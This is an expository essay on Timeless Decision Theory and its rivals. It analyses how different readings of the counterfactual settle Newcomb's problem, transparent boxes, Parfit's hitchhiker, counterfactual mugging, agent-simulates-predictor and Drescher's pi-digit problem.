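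Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, draws the same distinction in *notes on can you control the past*, though not to defend two-boxing. He writes that he personally can't control the past, but that his decision procedure controls the future of every one of its instances. The box is full because "The Algorithm" takes one box, and the predictor was looking at a different instance of it. Soares compares himself to a long calculation that contains a shorter one. In his example, one person checks on a calculator whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result, and another person later repeats that check while testing whether 1331 is prime. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. On this account, what Soares controls in Newcomb's problem depends on whether "I" means the person or the algorithm.

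### What is the "rest of universe"?

TDT's formula calculates the probability that an output would lead to an outcome given the "rest of universe". In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky explains the notation: P(X=x □→ Y | Z) is the probability, given Z, that setting node X to x leads to Y. He does not specify what belongs in Z. There are at least three candidates:

- **The starting state of the agent's computation.** This matches Yudkowsky's informal summary, in which the agent conditions on the known initial conditions of its decision. The contents of the box are not among them.
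- **Everything the agent has observed.** In the standard problem the opaque box is closed, so its contents are again left out.
- **Everything outside the computation.** This is the most literal interpretation, and it includes the box and whatever is in it.

The last candidate can lead to two-boxing even though the agent doesn't know what the box contains, because it restores the dominance argument. The agent values each option once for a full box and once for an empty one, then averages the results, and it must use the same weights for both options. If it gives "full" a weight of 99% when it supposes one-boxing and 1% when it supposes two-boxing, it is no longer holding the contents fixed, and it gets the usual one-boxing answer.

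Even with the box's contents in Z, the result depends on whether the agent learns Z before or after it sets the output. A commenter on Salamon's post explained the difference using aspirin. "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?" is about an intervention and concerns only the world in which one takes the aspirin. "I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would I still have it if I hadn't?" is a counterfactual in Pearl's stricter sense. It combines evidence from the actual world, where the headache is gone, with a hypothetical world where it may have continued.

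To apply the counterfactual method to Newcomb's problem, suppose that Z includes the fact that the box is empty, and that the agent starts by giving each output a 50% probability.

1. The agent updates on the empty box. It is now 99% likely that the output is "two-box" and the predictor was correct, and 1% likely that the output is "one-box" and the predictor made a mistake.
2. It sets the output to "one-box" but keeps its beliefs about whether the predictor made a mistake.
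3. It recomputes the prediction. If there was no mistake, the prediction is now one-boxing, so the probability that the box would have been full is 99%.

Setting the output to "two-box" instead gives a probability of 1%. Starting from a full box gives the same two figures. Including the contents in Z makes no difference, because the contents are evidence about the actual world and the agent recomputes them in the hypothetical one.

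If the agent sets the output first and learns Z afterwards, p₁ and p₂ are both 0 for an empty box and both 1 for a full one. This method also fails when the predictor is infallible. The combination of one-boxing and an empty box then has probability zero, so the formula, which conditions on it, gives no answer. To get an answer, we would have to cut the arrow from the prediction to the box as well, which means abandoning the predictor's rule for filling it.

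Yudkowsky's text favours the counterfactual method. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he writes that an agent that already knows something about the consequences of its output recomputes what those consequences would have been if the output had been different.

### Starting from the computation or from the agent

In a comment on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher proposed another formulation of TDT. In the original, the agent sees itself as an abstract computation that runs in one or more places, and it asks what its output causes. In Drescher's, it sees itself as a particular physical agent and asks what would be true "if-timelessly" it performed a particular act. The answer includes everything causally downstream of the computation that the agent approximately implements, wherever that computation runs.

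Drescher thought the two formulations were equivalent "unless I've misunderstood". They are equivalent if both pick out the same computation, because supposing the act "if-timelessly" means setting that computation's output. Both formulations then set the same node in the same graph, so p₁ and p₂ are the same.

Yudkowsky and Drescher identify the computation in different ways. In Yudkowsky's formula, "this computation" refers to itself. Drescher's version starts with a physical agent, so it needs a rule for which computation the agent implements. A brain carries out many computations, and we can describe each in more or less detail. If the description includes quirks missing from the predictor's model, the prediction is not a descendant of the computation, and the agent takes both boxes. If the description covers only what the agent and the model have in common, the agent takes one box. Drescher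 writes of a "suitably-specified" computation, but doesn't say how to specify it.

The equivalence also requires the agent's act to match its computation's output. If a cosmic ray makes the agent take one box when its computation outputs "two-box", the act and the output are no longer interchangeable. The two formulations agree only if we ignore such faults when we suppose the act, or give the graph separate nodes for the output and the act.

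Drescher wanted to start from the agent partly because CDT starts from a physical act and traces what it would cause. If TDT does too, we can compare their counterfactuals directly and ask which one should guide choice. He also thought that people probably reason about the consequences of their actions and are not built to follow TDT, so they would need to be persuaded to adopt it, perhaps after a predictor has already examined them.

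His other reason concerned personal identity. The original formulation seems to require an agent to identify with every instance of its computation before it starts to reason. Drescher found this plausible for exact copies, but not for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky. Drescher wants points for Drescher and Yudkowsky wants points for Yudkowsky, so any computation they share must be too abstract to include whose points matter. Rather than say that he *is* that computation, Drescher preferred to reason that if-timelessly he cooperates, so does Yudkowsky. He could then conclude that the two of them are in effect acting together, without having to assume it.

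A two-boxing causal decision theorist can agree about what is true if-timelessly the agent takes one box, but still object that a rational agent should care instead about what is true if-causally it does.

### Can causal decision theory take one box?

Conversely, a theory designed to take both boxes takes only one under some interpretations of its counterfactual. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that this is true of Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, which weights each outcome by the probability that it would happen if the agent performed the act.

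Gibbard and Harper call a state causally independent of a choice between two acts when it would hold under one act if and only if it would hold under the other. Because the million is already either in the box or not, they conclude that its presence is causally independent of the choice, which makes p₁ and p₂ equal.

Dorst asks what makes the predictor so reliable. The problem says only that its predictions are very likely to be right. He suggests that the reliability extends to other possible worlds, so that in the vast majority of nearby worlds in which the agent faces the choice, the prediction is correct. He calls this the "modal interpretation". In the usual semantics for counterfactuals, which comes from Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B is true in the closest possible worlds where A is true. Dorst's argument is then:

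1. There are nearby worlds in which the agent takes one box, and in those the predictor foresees one-boxing. So if the agent were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it.
2. By the same reasoning, if the agent were to take both, the predictor would have predicted that.
3. The million is in the box exactly when the predictor foresees one-boxing.
4. If the million were independent of the choice in Gibbard and Harper's sense, then by step 1 it would also be there if the agent took both boxes. The predictor would then have foreseen both one-boxing and two-boxing, which is impossible.

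We therefore have to give up either the modal interpretation or Gibbard and Harper's definition of independence. Dorst gives up the definition and offers a separate counterexample to it. Suppose today is someone's only chance to visit the zoo. If she goes, it was true a year ago that she was one year away from going, and if she stays at home, it wasn't. The definition implies that a fact about last year causally depends on what she does today, but causes do not come after their effects. Dorst concludes that counterfactuals do not distinguish causing something from determining it in some other way.

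If the predictor is correct in every nearby world, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. Dorst assigns a utility of 10 to $1,000, 100 to $1,000,000 and 101 to both together, so one-boxing is worth 100 and two-boxing 10. These utilities give the $1,000 more weight relative to the $1,000,000 than dollar amounts do, so the 0.001 threshold no longer applies. A predictor that is equally accurate about both choices would need to be about 52.9% accurate, instead of 50.05%, to make one-boxing better, which is still far below the 99% in his example.

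The weak point is step 1, which moves from "the vast majority of nearby worlds" to the closest ones. For Lewis, the closest world in which a two-boxer takes one box is normally one with the same past, including the same prediction. The predictor is wrong in that world, even if it is right in nearly all the other nearby worlds. Dorst replies that an agent can't be confident in the prediction while believing that the predictor is often wrong in nearby worlds, because for all the agent knows, the agent might be in one of them. But a causal decision theorist can say that such worlds are close to the actual one and still very unlikely to be actual. Dorst admits that his case for the modal interpretation rests largely on intuition.

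He sees three responses to his argument. One is to reject the modal interpretation. Another is to keep two-boxing and stop using counterfactuals to define CDT. The third, which he favours without arguing for it, is to keep Gibbard and Harper's theory and accept that they misapplied it, so that one-boxing is sometimes rational. Mohajeri (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about "conditional causal decision theory", a proposal associated with Dorothy Edgington. Although it is formulated in causal terms, Mohajeri argues that it gives the same verdict as EDT in every decision problem.

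Gibbard and Harper's formula and TDT's both contain the arrow □→, and neither determines a choice in Newcomb's problem until we interpret that arrow. TDT is more explicit about the interpretation because it evaluates the arrow by intervening on a graph, but this still leaves open how we draw the graph and which node we set.

### Do the two-boxing interpretations misrepresent TDT?

A defender of TDT can answer that Yudkowsky rules out all three two-boxing interpretations in the table. His formula sets the output of a computation, so the physical act is the wrong node to set. His one-sentence summary includes all other instances and simulations of the computation, which rules out setting only one instance. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he lists the predictor's past act among the descendants that the agent recalculates, so the agent can't hold the box's contents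 fixed. This is a convincing account of what Yudkowsky meant.

But all of this comes from the text around the formula. The formula has no rule for drawing arrows, and someone who applied it to a graph without an arrow from the output to the prediction would take both boxes without miscalculating. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims that TDT solves 95% of the Newcomblike problems he has seen in the literature, provided one sets it up correctly. He lists what setting up the graph correctly means among the topics the post leaves out, and adds that in philosophical thought experiments the causal structure is implicit in the story.

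The story of Andy and his copy supplies the structure, but the usual version of Newcomb's problem, as Dorst observes, doesn't specify why the predictor is reliable. Yudkowsky's argument for the logical node assumes that the agent's choice and the prediction remain correlated after the agent accounts for everything it knows about itself. If that knowledge explains the whole correlation, as the desire for gum did in the chewing-gum problem, the graph doesn't need an arrow from the logical node to the prediction. Without that arrow, p₁ and p₂ are equal and TDT takes both boxes.

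Yudkowsky sometimes suggests choosing the interpretation that makes the theory win. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he criticizes philosophers for treating counterfactuals as fixed. He argues that nobody can observe them and that we are free to construe them in whatever way produces a winning theory. This would exclude every interpretation that leaves the agent with $1,000. But if we choose the counterfactual because it makes the agent one-box, we can't also cite the agent's million as evidence that we chose the right one. A two-boxer could also still reply, as Lewis did, that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

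The defence is therefore strongest when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, since Yudkowsky says which arrows to draw in that case and supports the logical node with the independent argument about calculators. He acknowledges "visible incompletenesses" in how to draw graphs for computations that depend on one another, are only uncertainly correlated, or reason about each other without exact simulation. A predictor that studies the agent's character or reasons abstractly about its code could fall under any of these cases. For such a predictor, a defender of TDT can't dismiss two-boxing as a misreading without adding a rule that Yudkowsky did not provide.

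## What does the theory do once the agent knows what is in the box?

Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in them before choosing. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the first box. The rule has to specify what the agent sees because, if the predictor only had to foresee the choice, an agent could defeat her by taking both boxes whenever the second was full and only the second whenever it was empty.

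If the agent sees the million, it is certain that the box is full and stays certain whichever act it supposes, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1. EDT and CDT therefore agree, although with closed boxes they disagree about whether supposing one-boxing makes a full box more likely. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. The agent doesn't need the dominance principle to prefer two-boxing, because there is no unknown state of the world to reason about and it can compare the two sums directly.

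Most people who consider the case think the agent should take both boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, though he grants that one-boxers usually end up richer here too.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing even when the agent can see the million. Their main argument is that one-boxing pays. If the predictor is 99% accurate, someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million will find the second box empty 99 times out of 100. They also point out that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they could, and argue that when it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one had. They add that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. She expects $990,000 if the boxes are closed but only $11,000 if they are open, because the predictor can tell that she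 would take both on seeing the million.

Two-boxers can agree that it is worth binding oneself before the prediction, so the dispute is over whether it follows that one should act as though bound. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists reject this inference, including James Joyce, who told them in 2015 that he thinks rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* questions whether the agent really knows that the box is full. The predictor may work by simulating the agent in front of a full box, and the agent can't rule out being that simulation. Suppose the agent cares only about the money the real person gets. Taking both boxes then costs the real person about $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and gains them $1,000 if it isn't. Even a causal agent should therefore take one box once it puts the chance of being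 simulated above about 0.1%. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor who doesn't use simulations.

### Recomputing a fact the agent already knows

TDT has its own reason to leave the $1,000, which doesn't depend on the agent doubting what it sees. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent recomputes the descendants of its output, even those whose actual values it already knows. He illustrates this with the Parfit's hitchhiker problem in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*.

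A selfish agent is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take the agent to the city only if she expects it to pay her $100 once they arrive. She can't enforce the payment, and nothing else depends on whether the agent pays. She drives the agent to the city. Should the agent pay?

Suppose the driver is 99% accurate and dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. These figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares, though the fee in their version is $1,000 rather than $100. An agent who takes the rescue as given loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. Agents who follow CDT or EDT also refuse. The driver can foresee this, so they usually die in the desert.

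In the desert, the driver had to predict what the agent's computation would output once the agent was in the city. In TDT's calculation, her prediction and the rescue are therefore both descendants of that output.

- If the output is "pay", there is a 99% chance that the driver foresaw this and a 1% chance that she left the agent to die. The expected loss is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,099.
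- If the output is "refuse", there is a 99% chance that she left the agent to die and a 1% chance of a free ride. The expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

The agent pays, though it never doubts that it is in the city. When it considers not paying, it does not hold the rescue fixed, just as we do not hold Kennedy's death fixed when we ask what would have happened if Oswald had not fired.

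Yudkowsky emphasizes that the agent gets this answer in one step, without having made a promise or bound itself in the desert. It would pay even if it hadn't known at the time that the driver was predicting it. But it needs good reason to think that she predicted it with reasonable accuracy. If she had only guessed, the rescue would not have depended on the agent's output, and it would keep the $100.

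The same calculation applies to the transparent boxes. Setting the output for "I see two full boxes" to "take both" makes it 99% likely that the second box would have been empty. Assuming the agent takes whatever money is there when it sees an empty box, two-boxing is worth $11,000 and one-boxing is worth $990,010.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure. In both, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 if and only if the other party predicts that it will then give up a smaller sum. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the problems are presented, since one story emphasizes the money on the table and the other emphasizes death in the desert and a debt of gratitude. They conclude that we shouldn't put much weight on our intuitions about either case. The comparison makes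 it awkward to take both boxes and also pay the driver, but it gives a two-boxer no reason to switch to one-boxing rather than refuse to pay.

Recomputation matters in the ordinary problem too. An agent who knows that it follows a one-boxing theory can be 99% sure that the opaque box is full without looking inside, and might conclude that it should take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this objection to their own theory. They answer that when the agent supposes that it takes both boxes, it imagines its decision function having a different output. The prediction changes with that output, however confident the agent was about the actual prediction. Without this step, a one-boxing agent would switch to two-boxing as soon as it understood its own theory.

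### Does TDT hold its observations fixed?

LessWrong's reference page criticizes TDT for updating on its observations. If this means the agent holds what it has observed fixed, it takes both transparent boxes and refuses to pay the driver, as a causal agent would.

The page cites counterfactual mugging as evidence, a problem in which TDT fails to get the best result. But it also lists Parfit's hitchhiker as a case TDT wins. An agent that held the rescue fixed could not win that case, so "updating" can't mean holding every observation fixed. Yudkowsky's post works through the hitchhiker case, and its result is consistent with the page's verdict.

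Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, shows how both descriptions can be right. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, TDT reasons as follows:

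1. The agent has seen tails. The coin is not a descendant of its output, so the coin stays tails whichever output it supposes.
2. The prediction is a descendant of its output, so the agent recomputes it. If the output were "refuse", the predictor would have foreseen a refusal.
3. The prediction only affects the payoff if the coin lands heads. With the coin fixed at tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing.

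The agent refuses to pay, even after recomputing everything the rule tells it to recompute. To pay, it would have to ignore its observation of the coin and keep giving heads a weight of 50%. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory does this because it evaluates policies from before any observation. In a comment on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky told Dai that such a theory might not need to recompute the hitchhiker's rescue, since it never treated the rescue as settled.

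TDT treats an observed fact as changeable if the fact is downstream of its output and as settled otherwise. That is why it pays the driver and refuses the mugger. Its verdict for transparent boxes therefore depends on the arrow from the output to the prediction, and Drescher's case with a digit of pi calls that arrow into question.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* suggests that agents who follow TDT or its relatives may well take only one transparent box even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. It also reports that Yudkowsky called this version equivalent to counterfactual mugging. These claims are hard to combine, because if the two problems are equivalent and TDT refuses the mugger, we should expect TDT to take both boxes.

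The connection is clearer if we treat the predictor's mistake as a coin toss. As in Pearl's counterfactual method, the agent updates on what it sees and then holds its opinion about the mistake fixed. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and the agent sees a full box. If the agent had thought one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely beforehand, it still puts the chance of a mistake at 1%, and one-boxing is clearly better. If it had been 99.9% sure that it would take both boxes, the full box raises the probability of a mistake to about 91%. When the agent then supposes that it one-boxes, a mistaken predictor would have left the box empty, so p₁ is only 9%, while p₂ is 91%, and the agent takes both boxes.

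The recomputation favours one-boxing only if the agent gave one-boxing a prior probability of at least about 1%. An agent's expectation that it will one-box, or that it will two-box, can therefore confirm itself. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't specify what the agent should expect of itself before it chooses, and the question doesn't arise in the hitchhiker example, because the agent there has no reason to doubt the driver's accuracy. An updateless agent avoids the difficulty because it doesn't treat the full box as evidence of a mistaken prediction.

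### When the agent can run the predictor

An agent can also learn the prediction by calculating it. Drescher devised a problem of this kind, which decision theorists call "agent simulates predictor". The boxes are the usual closed ones. The predictor knows the agent's program but lacks the computing power to run it, so she has to reason about it in general terms. The agent knows the predictor's program too and has ample power to run it. (If each tried to run the other, neither would finish.)

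1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. It now regards the forecast as a known mathematical fact, like a product it has multiplied out, and holds it fixed when it supposes different choices.
3. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. This is so whether the forecast was one-boxing or two-boxing, so the agent takes both in either case.
4. The predictor can't run the agent, but she can follow this argument. She concludes that the agent will take both boxes whatever she forecasts, and leaves the opaque box empty.
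5. The agent runs her program, learns that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000.

The predictor was right, and the agent made no arithmetic error. A less powerful agent that couldn't run the predictor's program would not have known the forecast, and could have one-boxed and left with $1,000,000.

The loss comes from step 2, which claims both that the agent knows the forecast and that the forecast would have been the same if the agent's output had been different. The hitchhiker who follows TDT accepts the claim corresponding to the first but rejects the one corresponding to the second. It knows that the driver rescued it, but thinks she wouldn't have if its output had been "refuse". Giving the same answer here would mean recomputing the forecast.

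But TDT recomputes only the descendants of the agent's output, and it is unclear whether the forecast is one of them. The predictor reasons about what the agent's program will output, which suggests an arrow from the output to the forecast. The agent's program also runs the predictor's program before it chooses, which suggests an arrow from the forecast to the output. A causal graph can't contain both arrows, because they would form a loop. If the arrow runs from the output to the forecast, the agent recomputes the forecast and takes one box. If it runs the other way, TDT treats the forecast as fixed, and the agent takes both boxes. Yudkowsky lists the "logical ordering of moves" among TDT's open problems in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, so he doesn't claim to have a rule for choosing the direction.

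Ignoring one's observations doesn't solve the problem, because the agent hasn't observed anything and has only worked out a consequence of what it knew from the start. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows this with an agent that follows a version of updateless decision theory. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I choose this, I get that much", starting with a payoff of $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It makes the choice in the first proof it finds.

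The agent and the predictor use different axioms. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. The one using Peano arithmetic, the weaker system, has more computing power.

| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
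| Agent trusts predictor | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent can prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable. It can therefore prove that it one-boxes exactly when the predictor finds a proof that it does. It follows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. As long as ZFC is consistent, the agent can't prove that any choice pays $1,001,000, so it one-boxes.

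In the bottom row, the agent can check the predictor's whole search. If she has forecast one-boxing, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, which is the first payoff on its list, so it takes both. If she has forecast two-boxing, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it takes both again. The predictor has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so she leaves the box empty.

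A commenter on the post noted that the losing agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it is arguably right to take both boxes. An agent with no assurance that a prediction is reliable has little reason to give up $1,000 for it. But the commenter was still worried that the agent proves only that one-boxing pays $0, which supports taking both boxes. Because the agent in fact takes both, any statement that begins "if I take one box" is true simply because its "if" part is false, like the statements about Goodman's butter. We might therefore expect the agent to prove both that one-boxing pays $0 and that it pays $1,000,000, or else neither.

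Such a predictor reaches her forecast by reasoning about how this agent decides, and she would have filled the box for an agent that she could show would one-box. Another reply is therefore mistaken, namely that she is no better than a rock with "two-boxes" painted on it because her forecast doesn't vary with what the agent does.

One can also object that the problem is unfair, a question Chris Leong raises in a post indexed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide, but not if it rewards or punishes them for what they are predicted to do. By this standard the problem is fair, because the contents of the box depend only on the predicted choice. But a predictor with limited computing power may be able to follow the reasoning of an agent that thinks in general terms, and not that of an agent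 that reaches the same choice through a long simulation. How the agent decides then affects what the predictor can predict, and therefore what the agent gets.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game that raises the same problem without boxes. In the game, which Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number. Otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. If it treats the human's number as settled, its best reply is the number that brings the total to 10. A human who knows this can write 9 and leave the agent with 1. An agent that couldn't run the simulation might get an even split.

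The agent could avoid the loss in both games by refusing to run the simulation, but it doesn't have to. It loses the money because it uses the result, so it could instead decide how to respond to each possible forecast before calculating the forecast, and then keep to that decision. An agent that settled on one-boxing in this way could run the predictor's program and still leave the $1,000, and a predictor who could verify this would fill the box. But the agent has to work out some things first, including that it faces a predictor at all. The proposal therefore needs a rule for which of its own calculations the agent should use and which it should ignore.

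## How does a digit of pi lead the theory to take both boxes?

A TDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent-boxes problem because its output determines the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the other box. Drescher's pi-digit problem, which he posted in February 2010, keeps both links but adds a mathematical fact that also helps determine what is in that box. Under the definition of dependence that Yudkowsky had given Drescher, the agent has to suppose that this fact changes along with its choice. The two changes cancel out, so the other box is full whichever option the agent supposes it chooses, and it takes both boxes.

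In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky has the agent treat its choice as determining every instance of its own computation and of any other computation that depends on it. Drescher asked for a definition of this dependence because it extends TDT beyond exact copies of the agent. Yudkowsky's answer, which Drescher quotes in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, was that a computation D depends on the agent's decision computation C when, "if C has various logical outputs, we can infer new logical facts" about D's output in at least some cases. We infer these facts from what we currently know, which doesn't include every consequence of our beliefs. In the "nice" form of dependence, each possible output of C lets us infer the exact output of D. Otherwise, Yudkowsky thought, the agent might have to use probabilities for D's output.

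The definition works as intended when the predictor simulates the agent. If we suppose that the agent's computation outputs "one-box", we can infer that the simulation does too. But the definition also lets us use any other knowledge we have in the inference, and in Drescher's problem the agent has already seen what is in the box.

### The problem

The predictor uses two computations:

- **D** is an infallible simulation of the agent. It is true if the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it.
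- **E** is true if a certain digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks the digit's position at random, so far along that the agent cannot work the digit out. The agent knows the position, but can only give the digit a probability of 0.1 of being zero.

The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if exactly one of D and E is true, a condition logicians call "exclusive or", or xor. The agent knows this rule and sees the million in the box.

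One commenter worried that the problem would be contradictory for some agents, such as one that takes both boxes when the large box is full and only the large box when it is empty. Drescher replied that D always simulates the agent in front of a full box, even if the real box ends up empty. Every combination of agent and digit therefore gives a definite result.

### How the agent comes to "control" pi

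Under Yudkowsky's definition, the agent reasons as follows:

1. The box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. Suppose C outputs "one-box". D simulates C, so D is true. E must then be false, which means the digit isn't zero.
3. Suppose C outputs "two-box". D is then false, so E must be true and the digit is zero.
4. Each output of C lets the agent infer the exact value of E. E therefore depends on C, in the "nice" form, and the agent has to change E whenever it changes C.
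5. The agent recomputes what is in the box. If C outputs "one-box", D is true and E is false, so the box is full. If C outputs "two-box", D is false and E is true, so the box is again full.
6. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

TDT's rule for observed facts doesn't prevent this. The agent recomputes whether the million is in the box, as it does in the ordinary transparent-boxes problem, but the supposed change in the digit offsets the change in the prediction. The probability of a full box is therefore 1 under both suppositions.

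In Drescher's version, the agent also strongly prefers the digit to be zero, and TDT advises it to two-box for that reason. The extra $1,000 is enough to produce the same advice, but the preference shows more clearly what is wrong with the reasoning. A causal decision theorist might not object to the choice, since they would also take both transparent boxes, but the reasoning is wrong because nobody can choose what a digit of pi is.

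We can separate the reasoning from the choice by paying the agent $5,000 if the digit is *not* zero. Under Yudkowsky's definition, one-boxing is then worth $1,005,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. The agent takes one box, but does so to stop a digit of pi from being zero.

One reader thought that Drescher was objecting only to a word. She pointed out that by Yudkowsky's definition, the acidity of water "depends" on a litmus test, because we can infer the acidity from the result. She saw no harm in this unless one confused the definition with the everyday meaning of "depends". Drescher replied that the relation matters whatever it is called, because a TDT agent uses it to determine which other computations to alter when it alters its own output, and here it picks out a digit of pi.

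Another reader drew the causal graph, with an arrow from the digit to the box. He noticed that the agent could only get from the box to the digit by following this arrow backwards. EDT reasons that way, but he didn't think TDT allowed it. Drescher answered that the agent instead uses a separate link of logical dependence from its choice to the digit. TDT does have the agent alter whatever such links lead to.

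A variant called *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* removes the boxes. A friend, Alpha, puts either £1,000,000 or nothing in an envelope for the agent, depending on whether a remote digit of pi is odd or even. The predictor knows what Alpha decided. She offers the agent £10 and truthfully announces that she predicted the agent would refuse it if and only if the million is in the envelope.

Under the inferential definition, the digit again depends on the agent's choice. If the agent refuses, it can infer that the envelope is full, so it turns down the £10, but refusing does not bring about the million. If the predictor makes the offer only when her announcement would be true, and Alpha fills the envelope half the time, then agents who would take the £10 average £500,005 and agents who would refuse it average £500,000. A commenter on *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* contrasted this with Newcomb's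 problem, where he thought the agent can choose what the opaque box contains.

### Holding the digit fixed

If the agent instead keeps the digit fixed and lets the contents of the large box vary, two-boxing no longer looks better. The table compares two agents that would each take both boxes if the large one were empty. If they saw the million, one would leave the $1,000 and the other would take it.

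| On seeing the million | Digit not zero (90%) | Digit zero (10%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Box full: $1,000,000 | Box empty: $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | Box empty: $1,000 | Box full: $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

Wei Dai used these payoffs in a comment, except that his program also pays $1 billion if the digit is zero. The extra payment represents the preference in Drescher's version. It adds $100 million to the expected payoff of each policy, because the digit has the same 10% chance of being zero under both. The expected payoff of one-boxing is still $799,100 higher.

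Drescher makes the same comparison by imagining many trials, each with a different agent and a different digit. The digit is zero for about 10% of both the one-boxers and the two-boxers. But about 90% of the one-boxers get the million, compared with about 10% of the two-boxers.

A commenter objected that the agent has already seen the million, so it should compare itself only with others who have seen it. Every two-boxer in that group has a digit of zero and leaves with $1,001,000. In the ordinary transparent-boxes problem with an infallible predictor, no two-boxer sees the million, so an agent cannot hope to be one who does. Here such two-boxers exist and win more than anyone else, so why shouldn't the agent choose to join them?

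Drescher answered that this reasoning fails if the box would probably have been empty had the agent been going to take both. The comparison among people who saw the million leaves out the roughly nine in ten two-boxers who found an empty box. The two sides already disagree about whether the agent should leave them out in the transparent-boxes problem. Drescher recognized this and declined to repeat the whole debate in the thread.

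The table uses the probability that the agent gave to the digit before it looked. If the agent first updates on the full box and then holds the digit fixed, its expectation about its own choice can be self-confirming, as can happen with a transparent-boxes predictor who sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that was nearly sure it would take both boxes treats the full box as evidence that the digit is zero. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the agent had given itself at least about a 10% chance of one-boxing.

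Another commenter's solution therefore works only for some agents. He said he knew he was a one-boxer, so D was true, E was false, and he could take one box and get $1,000,000. But someone equally sure of being a two-boxer could conclude that the digit was zero and take both boxes.

Yudkowsky gave an example in which no expectation leads to a good result. Someone asks the agent to pick red or green, and tells it that a simulation of it, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour the agent picks, it can infer that the other was right. Yudkowsky thought the right colour should stay fixed when the agent considers changing its mind, but the agent's opinion about which colour is right changes as soon as it does so. He wasn't sure how to reconcile this with TDT. Drescher considered the two choices equally bad and suggested flipping a coin. TDT can still give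 an answer, since Yudkowsky called the problem "unsolvable" only in the sense that the agent ends up badly whatever it picks.

### A graph of mathematical facts

Yudkowsky suggested two ways to repair the theory. One was to construct a directed graph of mathematics, with arrows showing which facts make which other facts true. The agent could then intervene on a mathematical fact as it intervenes on a physical one. In the pi-digit problem, D and E would each have an arrow to the fact "exactly one of D and E is true":

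D → (D xor E) ← E

Changing D would then change whether exactly one of the two is true, and E would stay as it was.

This gives the right answer, but we need a reason to draw the arrows that way. We can infer any one of the three facts from the other two, so logic alone doesn't determine which to hold fixed. Yudkowsky found it intuitive that a different decision would change "D xor E" but not the digit. He admitted he hadn't made this intuition precise, because D is just as constant as E, and changing any of the facts makes the model equally inconsistent.

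Mathematicians do seem to distinguish among implications. Yudkowsky observes, in a passage quoted in Drescher's post, that mathematicians believed the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. They treat that implication differently from "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", though both are logically valid. But nobody had turned this practice into a rule for drawing graphs.

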